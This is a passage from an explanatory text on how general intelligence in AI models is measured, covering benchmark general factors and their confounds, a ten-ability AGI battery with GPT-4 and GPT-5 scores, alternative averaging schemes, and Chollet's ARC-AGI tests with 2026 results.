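The units are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so an index value of 167 is neither a percentage nor a comparison with people. The index is a convenient summary if models have a general factor, but it is not evidence that they do, because the formula assumes that one dimension is enough. Like a g score, it can also hide uneven abilities.

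### Why unrelated benchmarks can correlate

Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark is the sum of a trend, which depends only on its release date, and noise that affects only that benchmark. Suppose also that, across models, the trend has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, so each benchmark has a total variance of 5. Two benchmarks share only the trend, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. A general factor would then explain 80% of the variance in ten such benchmarks, more than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found. Yet among models released on the same day, a good score on one benchmark would not predict a good score on another.

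Common ancestry causes a different problem, because developers often make new models by training an existing one further. If 100 models descend from one base model and 100 from another, and the first base is better at both law and chemistry, scores in the two subjects will correlate strongly across all 200 models, even though there are only two independent cases. If the first base had been better at law and the second at chemistry, the correlation would have been strongly negative. Ilić and Gignac removed models that had similar names and the same number of parameters, but descendants of the same base can have quite different names.

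Even separately trained models are less independent than people. Developers train them on much of the same web text and, as Krakauer points out, try to improve results on the same well-known benchmarks. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The models on a leaderboard are therefore not a random sample from any stable population.

Saturation, by contrast, weakens correlations. If only a few leading models are tested on the two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8, and the shared part of their scores has a variance of 1 instead of 4, the correlation falls to 0.5, although the benchmarks and the noise have not changed. When the best models all score close to the maximum, the remaining differences may reflect little more than ambiguous or wrongly marked questions.

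This makes it hard to interpret what Krakauer calls the rise and fall of the general factor. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period, using the same benchmarks as before except GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
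| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The first and last figures mean very little. Three models can differ in at most two independent ways, so the first component must account for at least half the variance even if the scores are random. With four models, it must account for at least a third.

Krakauer also reports second eigenvalues of 1.24 and 1.88 for these periods, but both are too large to be consistent with the first component's share of the variance. Four benchmarks have a total variance of 4, so in the earliest period, a first component with 79% of it leaves only 0.84. This rules out a second factor under the common rule of keeping only factors whose eigenvalues exceed 1. In the latest period, the second eigenvalue can be at most 1.44, so a second factor is still possible, but Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm it.

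Krakauer has better evidence for a decline between the two middle periods. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. He attributes this to companies moving away from a shared approach and starting to build models specialised for reasoning or programming. However, a narrower range of general ability among the models would have the same effect. With the noise unchanged, halving that range would reduce the share from 92% to about 75%. The average score rose from 59% to 80%, so the models may well have been crowding towards the top of the scale.

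### Removing the trend

Researchers can remove the effect of release date by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. If the line predicts 60% on MATH for a model released in a given month and the model scores 70%, its adjusted score is +10. Researchers then correlate the adjusted scores between benchmarks. A positive correlation means that models that do better than their release date predicts on one benchmark also tend to do so on the other.

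When Krakauer adjusted for release date across his 19 models, it explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. All ten correlations remained positive after the adjustment, averaging 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. The trend over time had made the general factor look stronger, but it explained only part of it.

The adjusted figure has its own bias. Newer models do better because developers have used more computation, better data and better methods. If those improvements raised a real general ability, removing the trend also removes part of that ability from the figure. A straight line may also fit progress badly and leave some of the trend in place.

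Krakauer then looks for trade-offs between abilities by subtracting the general component from the scores. Most of the correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, but the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such trade-offs. His five benchmarks have almost equal weights, so removing the component is close to subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores. The remainders must add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/4, which is very close to the −0.24 he found.

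Among these correlations, those between MATH and GPQA Diamond and between GSM8K and HumanEval remain positive. The same pairs also have the highest correlations after Krakauer removes the time trend, at 0.86 and 0.90, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at only 0.47. This is reasonable evidence that the benchmarks form smaller groups beneath the general factor, though it comes from only 19 models.

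### Controlling for size

Larger models may also do better on all kinds of benchmarks. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Kearns argues that such a factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. To test this, he fitted a curve for each task that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters. The curve has the same S shape as Epoch's, but starts at the score a model would get by guessing, such as 50% on a task with two options. Size explained 52% of the variation in scores on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying.

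Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but 0.48 is still about as high as the average correlation among human ability tests. Some of the remaining correlation could still reflect scale, because parameter count does not measure the amount of training data.

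Kearns's stronger claim is based on a new factor model in which an AI model's size affects several abilities, which in turn affect its scores. In this factor model, the factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

His own comparison undermines this conclusion. Unlike the ordinary model, the new one includes size and converts the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and for the flattening near 100%. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, nearly the same as with size included, so the conversion split the dominant factor. The new factors can also correlate with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them, as there could be above Burnell and colleagues' three.

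Including size improved the model on two standard measures that balance accuracy against complexity, but other measures of fit became slightly worse. Kearns also tested whether the abilities his model estimates could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. They predicted scores better than principal components did on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

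### What a general factor says about models

A general factor is useful for prediction. If 12 benchmarks all correlate at 0.73 and a model scores one standard deviation above average on 11 of them, its expected score on the twelfth is 0.97 standard deviations above average. The typical error is about 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1 if the other scores were unknown. But the prediction applies only to benchmarks and models similar to those already analyzed. The weak result with Raven's matrices shows how the prediction could fail on a different kind of test.

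The general factor does not measure how capable the models are in absolute terms. Subtracting 20 points from every score would leave the correlations unchanged, so a group of poor models could have as strong a general factor as a group of excellent ones. Ilić and Gignac's models averaged only 18% on GSM8K, so they could have a strong general factor and still fail most school arithmetic problems. Showing that a machine has reached human level requires human scores for comparison and evidence that a given score reflects the same ability in humans and machines.

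A strong general factor also does not show that each model has one general ability. Models could learn law, chemistry and programming separately, and their scores would still show a general factor if the developers with the most computers taught their models all three. Thomson's explanation of g also applies, with overlapping skills or training material in place of his mental bonds. But a strong general factor does make it harder to claim that benchmarks measure distinct abilities. Kearns explains that if mathematics tests correlate no better with each other than with history tests, their scores are no evidence that a model has a separate mathematical ability.

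AI developers can investigate causes in a way that psychologists cannot, because they can copy a test-taker exactly. They could train one copy of a model on extra mathematics and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then test both on law and programming. If the copy trained on mathematics scored higher, the difference could not be due to release date, size or ancestry.

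## Testing the component abilities one by one

A general factor summarises the tests that models have taken, so it cannot reveal a weakness in an ability that none of those tests covers. A model could score highest in law, mathematics and programming and still be unable to remember a user's name the next day. Psychologists find such gaps in people by listing the main abilities and testing each one separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machines, using a list taken from the CHC theory of human abilities. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the main writers on that theory, and Marcus, the critic of scaling. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

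### Ten abilities at ten points each

The battery covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models on it:

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Count someone's pens after she buys several bags of them | 4 | 10 |
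| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps inside a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
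| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that will not fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 12 of its 30 extra points from handling images and sound, which the GPT-4 of 2023 could not do at all. Another ten came from mathematics, reading and writing, seven from reasoning and one from general knowledge. In total, GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which a model can learn from text, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are for a model more than a year old.

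The battery describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time, and two graders may reach different totals. Each broad ability divides into narrower ones, most of which have a pass mark. For example, a system earns both points for science if it gets the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) in the Advanced Placement exams that American teenagers take. To score induction, the researchers give the system two private sets of Raven's matrices, one in words and one in pictures. On each set, the system gets one point for reaching the human median and two for reaching the 90th percentile. GPT-5 got two of the four points.

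Because of the pass marks, a zero doesn't always mean that an ability is absent. Four points depend on not making up facts. One sample question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. To earn the points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions, without using a search engine. Models with rates of 6% and 60% would both get zero. Similarly, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks to earn the two points for visual reasoning.

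Full marks are also harder to get than the definition suggests. About nine in ten people would miss full marks on the matrices alone, and the mathematics includes multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything tested, not just any college graduate. A typical graduate would therefore score less than 100%, perhaps much less. Researchers would need to give the whole battery to people to know how far GPT-5 is behind a typical graduate.

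### Memory from one session to the next

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because the tester must present information in one session and ask about it in another, with external tools such as internet search switched off. In one task, the tester teaches the system a named cipher and later asks for a message in that cipher. Other tasks ask the system to match voices to names, recall the plot of a story and follow a user's punctuation preferences a week after hearing them. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three kinds of memory: linking unrelated things, remembering the gist and repeating something exactly.

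Users may not notice this gap, because software can load earlier conversations into the text a model reads at the start of each session, and that text can be very long. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and will not work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Search engines similarly compensate for a model's unreliable recall of facts, but looking things up in a database does not replace learning from experience. The researchers suggest that a real long-term memory might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

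It is debatable whether switching off the tools is fair. A doctor who consults her patients' records does not have amnesia, and failing a memory test without them would not show that she couldn't practise medicine. Someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know how the model performs with its notes. The rule makes more sense for someone asking what training has produced, because it separates the network from the software around it. Notes are also limited, because they contain only what seemed worth recording at the time, and a written description of a voice is not much help in recognising it.

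### An average or a weakest link

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally because they were uncertain how much each should count. On-the-spot reasoning might deserve more weight because it predicts people's performance on many other tests, but it may not do the same for AI systems. The choice of weights makes little difference to GPT-5's total. Counting memory storage twice would lower it to 52%, and counting mathematics twice would raise it to 61%. Counting any other ability twice would give a result within this range.

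The method of combining the scores matters far more. The arithmetic mean of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 0%, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. If it had scored 30% there and everything else had stayed the same, the arithmetic mean would be 60% and the geometric mean 54%.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part can limit the whole. His alternative uses a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores, each average is

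AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. For two abilities with scores of 90% and 10%, the three averages are 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati calculates AGI(p) for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results to get his coherence score. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

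He gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, one point more than the published total. He gives its geometric mean as 16% rather than 0% because he replaces any zero with a tiny positive floor. The result depends heavily on the floor chosen. With the published scores, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives 15%, a floor a hundred times smaller gives 10%, and a floor of 1% gives 39%. A battery that awards whole points cannot distinguish between these floors. The coherence score is much less sensitive to the floor, and GPT-5 still scores about 22% if zeros are left as zeros.

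The best argument for a stricter average is that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and concede that such a system would be severely limited, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

But a strict average also produces strange rankings. A system that scored 25% on all ten abilities would have a coherence score of 25%, which would rank it above GPT-5. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would get about 36%, less than a system that scored 40% on everything, though it is hard to believe that the second system is more intelligent. A person blind from birth might score zero for visual processing and so have a geometric mean of zero, but that would not show that the person lacks general intelligence.

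Brain injuries show why people disagree about this. After an operation in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories and needed care for the rest of his life, yet he still scored above average on a standard intelligence test. He kept his general intelligence if that means the ability to solve the problem at hand, in which case a zero for memory storage should not greatly lower the total, but he lost much of it if it means the ability to manage one's affairs over months and years.

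Fourati also compares his results with other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, one version of GPT-5 got about 18% and another about 10%, both closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to its average. This only weakly supports the coherence score, because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard the questions are. The puzzles also don't require a system to remember earlier sessions, whereas GPT-5's zero for memory storage lowers its coherence score more than any other result.

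Strictness also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability as well as between them. GPT-4 got full marks for common sense, science, social science and history but zero for culture, which covers current affairs and famous people and works, so its general knowledge score falls from 80% to about 6%. With enough subdivisions, almost any system or person would fail something and score near zero.

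No single average suits every task. Writing software with a colleague for a month requires memory, reasoning and reading together, so a complete failure in one could ruin the work. Answering unrelated questions about history and chemistry relies much less on most of the ten abilities. For someone who knows the task, the ten separate scores are more useful than either total.

### Matrices, boxes and cards

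The NeuroCognition benchmark of Haznitrama and colleagues covers only three abilities but tests each in several ways. It adapts tests that psychologists and doctors use with people. The models tested include some later than GPT-5, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its version of Raven's matrices comes both as pictures and as grids of letters, digits and symbols. In the spatial working memory test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens, and each token moves to a new box once found. To do well, the player has to remember which boxes are empty and which have already held a token. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the player has to work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether each match is right or wrong. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning and the player has to work out the new one.

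To score the box test, Haznitrama and colleagues multiply the share of tokens found by the share of guesses that were not pointless. A player who finds every token in 20 guesses but reopens two boxes already known to be empty gets 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The models see the full history of their moves at every turn, because they would otherwise remember nothing between turns. Seeing the history removes much of what makes the test hard for people. When 11 volunteers could also see it, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98.

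| Box test | People, no history | People, with history | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Text, hard | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pictures, easy | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Pictures, hard | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the boxes, while models struggle to use information they already have. The results on pictures suggest that at least some models simply had trouble reading the pictures. In the easy picture version, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast used all 64 guesses in each run, and on average 51 of them named a box that did not exist. It kept track of the boxes almost perfectly when it could read about them in text, so it probably had trouble reading the grid. GPT-5's score on the hard version rose from 0.63 to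 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no information. A low score on a working memory test can therefore reflect poor vision instead of poor memory, and testing the same ability in more than one format helps to distinguish the two.

Results on the matrices also depend on the format, and people and models do better on different formats. In an earlier study, people got 81% of the picture puzzles right, while the nine volunteers who tried the text puzzles got about 44%. GPT-5 got 28% of the picture puzzles right and between 54% and 61% of the text puzzles, depending on whether it chose an answer from a list or wrote its own. Gemini 3 Pro got 40% of the picture puzzles right, and Qwen3-VL, an open model from China, got 49%. Guessing would give 12.5%. By these scores, GPT-5 is better than people at abstract reasoning in text and worse in pictures, though the comparison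 is rough because the human scores come from different people and one group was very small.

The models did best at card sorting, where several reached the human range. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, gave GPT-5 zero for adaptation, which their ten-ability battery measures with a card-sorting test. The scoring may explain part of the difference. NeuroCognition gives partial credit, dividing five by the number of guesses needed to complete each rule, so a player who takes eight guesses gets 0.625 for that rule. The ten-ability battery gives the point for fewer than 15 errors. When the weaker models in NeuroCognition failed on pictures, they had usually found the right rule but then stopped following it or returned to one already shown to be wrong.

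The combined NeuroCognition score correlated strongly (0.86) with the ten models' average on standard benchmarks, though the picture matrices alone did not. The total for the three tests therefore gives much the same information as that average, and the new information is in the separate scores.

### Rating the questions

Researchers can also start from the questions and rate what each one demands, as Lexin Zhou and colleagues did in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing rising levels of one demand, such as knowledge or reasoning, and automatically rated questions from 63 tasks against them. A model's ability on each rubric is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with high knowledge but low reasoning ability should answer an obscure factual question but fail a long deduction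 about familiar things.

This makes a profile testable, because a wrong profile will produce wrong predictions. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether 15 language models would answer individual questions correctly. Their predictions were better than those of systems trained directly on the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. However, the ratings cannot show whether a model remembers anything the next day if every question fits into a single session.

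### Which abilities belong on the list

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also divides cognition into ten abilities, but it separates some that Hendrycks and colleagues combine with others. For example, it lists social cognition as its own ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues put recognising emotions in faces under visual processing and understanding what other people know or believe under reasoning. That understanding is worth 2 points out of 100 in their battery, whereas social cognition would be worth 10 if the DeepMind list were scored the same way. Experts who agree that a battery should be broad can still disagree about how to divide it, and when every ability has equal weight, those divisions affect how much each skill counts towards the total.

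Human test scores can't settle which list of abilities is right for machines. Psychologists discovered the abilities in CHC theory by studying how people differ. If nearly everyone can do something equally well, scores on it barely vary, and factor analysis will not detect it. Almost any adult can remember at noon what they planned to do at nine, so psychologists have little reason to include this in an intelligence test, but a machine might fail at such things. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by including tasks that ordinary intelligence tests leave out, such as remembering a user's preferences.

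People differ in how quickly they do simple tasks, so speed is part of the theory and counts for a tenth of the marks, as much as reasoning. But a machine's speed depends partly on its chips, and a company could raise the score by buying faster ones without changing what the model knows or can work out.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. That is reasonable for judging the claim about scaling, which concerns concepts and general intelligence. But the exclusion is not entirely consistent, because one of the speed tasks is drawing circles with a mouse, and hearing is worth ten points.

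A more serious gap is that acting over time counts for little. Planning is worth one point. One sample task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities, given which have direct flights and when the traveller has to meet a friend. A system could earn that point without being able to book the flights, notice a week later that one had been cancelled, and rearrange the rest of the trip.

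## Testing how efficiently a system learns new tasks

GPT-5's full marks for mathematics in the ten-ability battery don't show how much practice it needed. François Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that a skill is only the product of that process. His ARC-AGI tests are designed to measure this efficiency by giving people and machines tasks that neither has seen before. On the newest version, the best AI score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

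### How developers can buy a skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance. One way is to build in their own knowledge. For example, an engineer can solve an IQ puzzle and write a program that outputs the solution. The engineer did the thinking, and the program doesn't help with a different puzzle.

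Developers can also supply data. Suppose a program stores millions of screens from a video game, each with a good move. On a new screen, it plays the move stored with the most similar old screen. With enough screens it will play this game well, but storing even more would not enable it to play a different one.

Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can use an unfamiliar character well at the first attempt. Within days of the system's public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

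Skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that are also useful for other tasks. The same inference fails for a machine that engineers built only to play chess. In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning systems worked much like the program with the stored screens. He allowed that later systems might generalise better, but said high skill at a known task would not be enough to show it.

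### Generalization divided by priors and experience

Chollet turned this view into a formula. Each task contributes the skill that the system reaches, multiplied by how far the task goes beyond the training examples, and divided by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience. The system's intelligence is its average contribution over a chosen range of tasks:

I = Avg_T [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p_C × GD / (P + E) ]

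Here θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving task T, and ω_T is the value the tester puts on solving it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of situations and feedback during training, and p_C is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that end in success, so a system loses credit if it learns the task only some of the time.

The other three terms are expressed as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. That length is the same kind of quantity as K in Legg and Hutter's formula. P, for priors, is the fraction that the system's initial state supplies. E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. GD, for generalization difficulty, is the fraction still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

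Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long. A system starts with 20 of those bits, gets 30 from the training examples and supplies the other 50 itself. Then P is 0.2, E is 0.3 and GD is 0.5, so the fraction is 0.5/0.5, or 1. A slower learner starts with the same 20 bits but has to see the 30 bits from the examples three times before absorbing them. Chollet counts relevant information each time the system sees it until the system has absorbed it, so E is 0.9 and the fraction is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. Both learners end up equally skilled, but the first scores more than twice as high.

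A system that started with the whole solution would have a GD of 0 and earn no credit for the task, however well it performed. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, would give credit even to an enormous table of stored answers.

Chollet also disagrees with them about simplicity. In one of his examples, a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and then has to label −0.1, for which the correct answer is "true". The simplest rule that fits the first two points, "true if above zero", gets the third one wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes a longer program than summarising the past. But the example shows only that the simplest rule can fail, because if −0.1 had been "false", the simple rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

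Nobody can compute GD, P or E, because each depends on finding shortest programs, and no general method can do that. A tester also can't know p_C for any realistic task, because that would require the probability of every training sequence the system might encounter. The tester chooses the remaining terms, θ_T and ω_T. Chollet intended the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. Since testers can't measure priors, he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar ones.

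### Four kinds of starting knowledge

To compare machines with people, a test should therefore assume only what people know without being taught. Chollet took his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions that people are born with:

| Core knowledge | What people assume | Example from Chollet's puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and elementary physics | Things hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact | A shape moves until it touches another |
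| Agents and goals | Some things act to reach goals, and do so efficiently | A line turns at obstacles on its way to a target |
| Numbers | Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted | The answer is the shape that appears most often |
| Geometry and topology | Things have distances, directions, insides and outsides | The answer completes a symmetrical pattern |

Words, arrows and pictures of cats are not on the list, because people have to learn what they mean. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists have not established exactly what is innate, so the list may be wrong in places.

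### Solving a grid puzzle

Each puzzle in Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 pairs on average. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, choosing its height and width. Grids have up to 30 cells on a side and up to ten colours. Chollet allowed three attempts, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

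In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A smaller version fits in a row of ten cells, with one red cell and one blue cell:

| | Red starts in cell | Blue stays in cell | Red ends in cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Example 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Example 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Test | 10 | 2 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "move red four cells to the right". The second example rules this out, because red moves left, but "move red four cells towards blue" still fits. In the third, red moves only two cells and stops beside blue. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits all three examples and gives cell 3 as the answer to the test.

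To find this rule, a solver has to treat the red cells before and after as one object that has moved, and contact as a reason to stop. Both ideas are core knowledge. Without them, a program could fit the examples equally well by storing the answers 5, 4 and 4, which would be useless for the test. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the solver used the intended rule. Variants such as ConceptARC and PotARCin address this problem.

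Of the 1,000 puzzles in the 2019 collection, 400 are for training and 400 are for public evaluation. Chollet kept the other 200 private so that developers could not write solutions in advance. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle, which shows that the puzzles are solvable but not how well a typical person would do.

### From puzzles to unexplained games

Chollet listed several other weaknesses in 2019. He had no measure of how much generalization each puzzle required, and nobody had shown that a good score predicted success at anything else. The test had only 1,000 puzzles, and some might be similar enough for a program to take shortcuts. Marking each answer only right or wrong hid partial progress. He suggested letting test-takers ask for more examples and scoring them by how much feedback they needed.

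Two later versions addressed some of these problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions. Chollet co-founded the foundation, usually called ARC Prize, with Mike Knoop.

| Version | Task | What it added | Typical time for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | New rules to infer from a few examples | About 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | Several steps of reasoning, rules applied in sequence, symbols to interpret | About 5 minutes |
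| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | Exploring, working out the goal, planning | A few minutes for most games |

For the second version, the foundation tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. The best models now score above 90% on both sets of grid puzzles, and the foundation suspects this is partly because they have practised on similar ones. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover most of the kinds of puzzle in the test.

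The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of digits in a prompt that did not mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each digit stood for. Its reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the ARC-AGI colour code does. This strongly suggests that its training data contained ARC-AGI material, but it does not show that the model had memorised the answers to the puzzles, which were private.

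ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. A player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In an invented example, the player might discover on the first level that one key moves a square, on the second that the square can push blocks, and on the third that pushing a block onto a yellow patch opens a wall. Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

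The designers excluded letters, numerals and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the first, which is intentionally easy. To keep the games different from one another, they looked for single programs that could solve two games. If such a program was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar.

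This version tests planning, which was worth only one point in a hundred in the ten-ability battery. Players of the games have to decide which actions will reveal useful evidence, whereas the grid puzzles show all of it from the start.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions that a player takes to finish a level. An AI system's score for a level is

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

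If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. With 100 actions it scores 1%. Scores are capped at 100%, so a system that needs only 5 actions gets 100% instead of 400%. This prevents exceptional efficiency on one level from making up for failure on another. ARC Prize averages the results over levels and games.

The human figure comes from the second best of ten first-time players. Leaving out the best result reduces the effect of luck, but the standard is still high, because the second best of ten people is on average at about the 82nd percentile.

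The foundation says it counts actions because doing so gives people and machines the same unit, penalises systems that try everything, and reflects that actions in the real world can be risky. It also admits that reducing efficiency to one number is an "opinionated decision". The rule doesn't count reasoning, so a model can generate thousands of tokens before pressing a key without lowering its score. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run, which partly makes up for this.

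Squaring makes the results harder to interpret. A score of 30% could come from a system that finishes every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as the human baseline, or from one that plays 30% of the levels perfectly and never finishes the others. A system that completed every level but took ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1%, which looks like almost total failure. The squared score is a reasonable way to discourage blind searching, but it would be useful to publish the share of levels completed as well.

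The baseline also causes confusion about how well people do. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that every game is solvable, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, the score a player would get by taking 44% more actions than the baseline on every level. Alberto claims in a newsletter article, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but it based its estimate on the official records of play, whereas Alberto's article gives no data.

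OpenAI adds that models are not told how they will be scored, so a model could lose marks for exploring a game thoroughly before trying to win.

### Scores during 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading AI system scored below 1%. The later scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its report on GPT-6 Astra. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

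| Date | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
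| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Not stated |

ARC Prize probably ran the November tests in much the same way as the one in which Astra scored 99.9%, since its results page lists only that score for GPT-6 and omits the 62.7%. In any case, differences of one or two points between the leading models mean little because the test is saturated.

ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models that score similarly on the grid puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and 83.9% and 81.7% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3's games, Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Different harnesses might explain part of this gap, but the gap suggests the games require something the puzzles do not.

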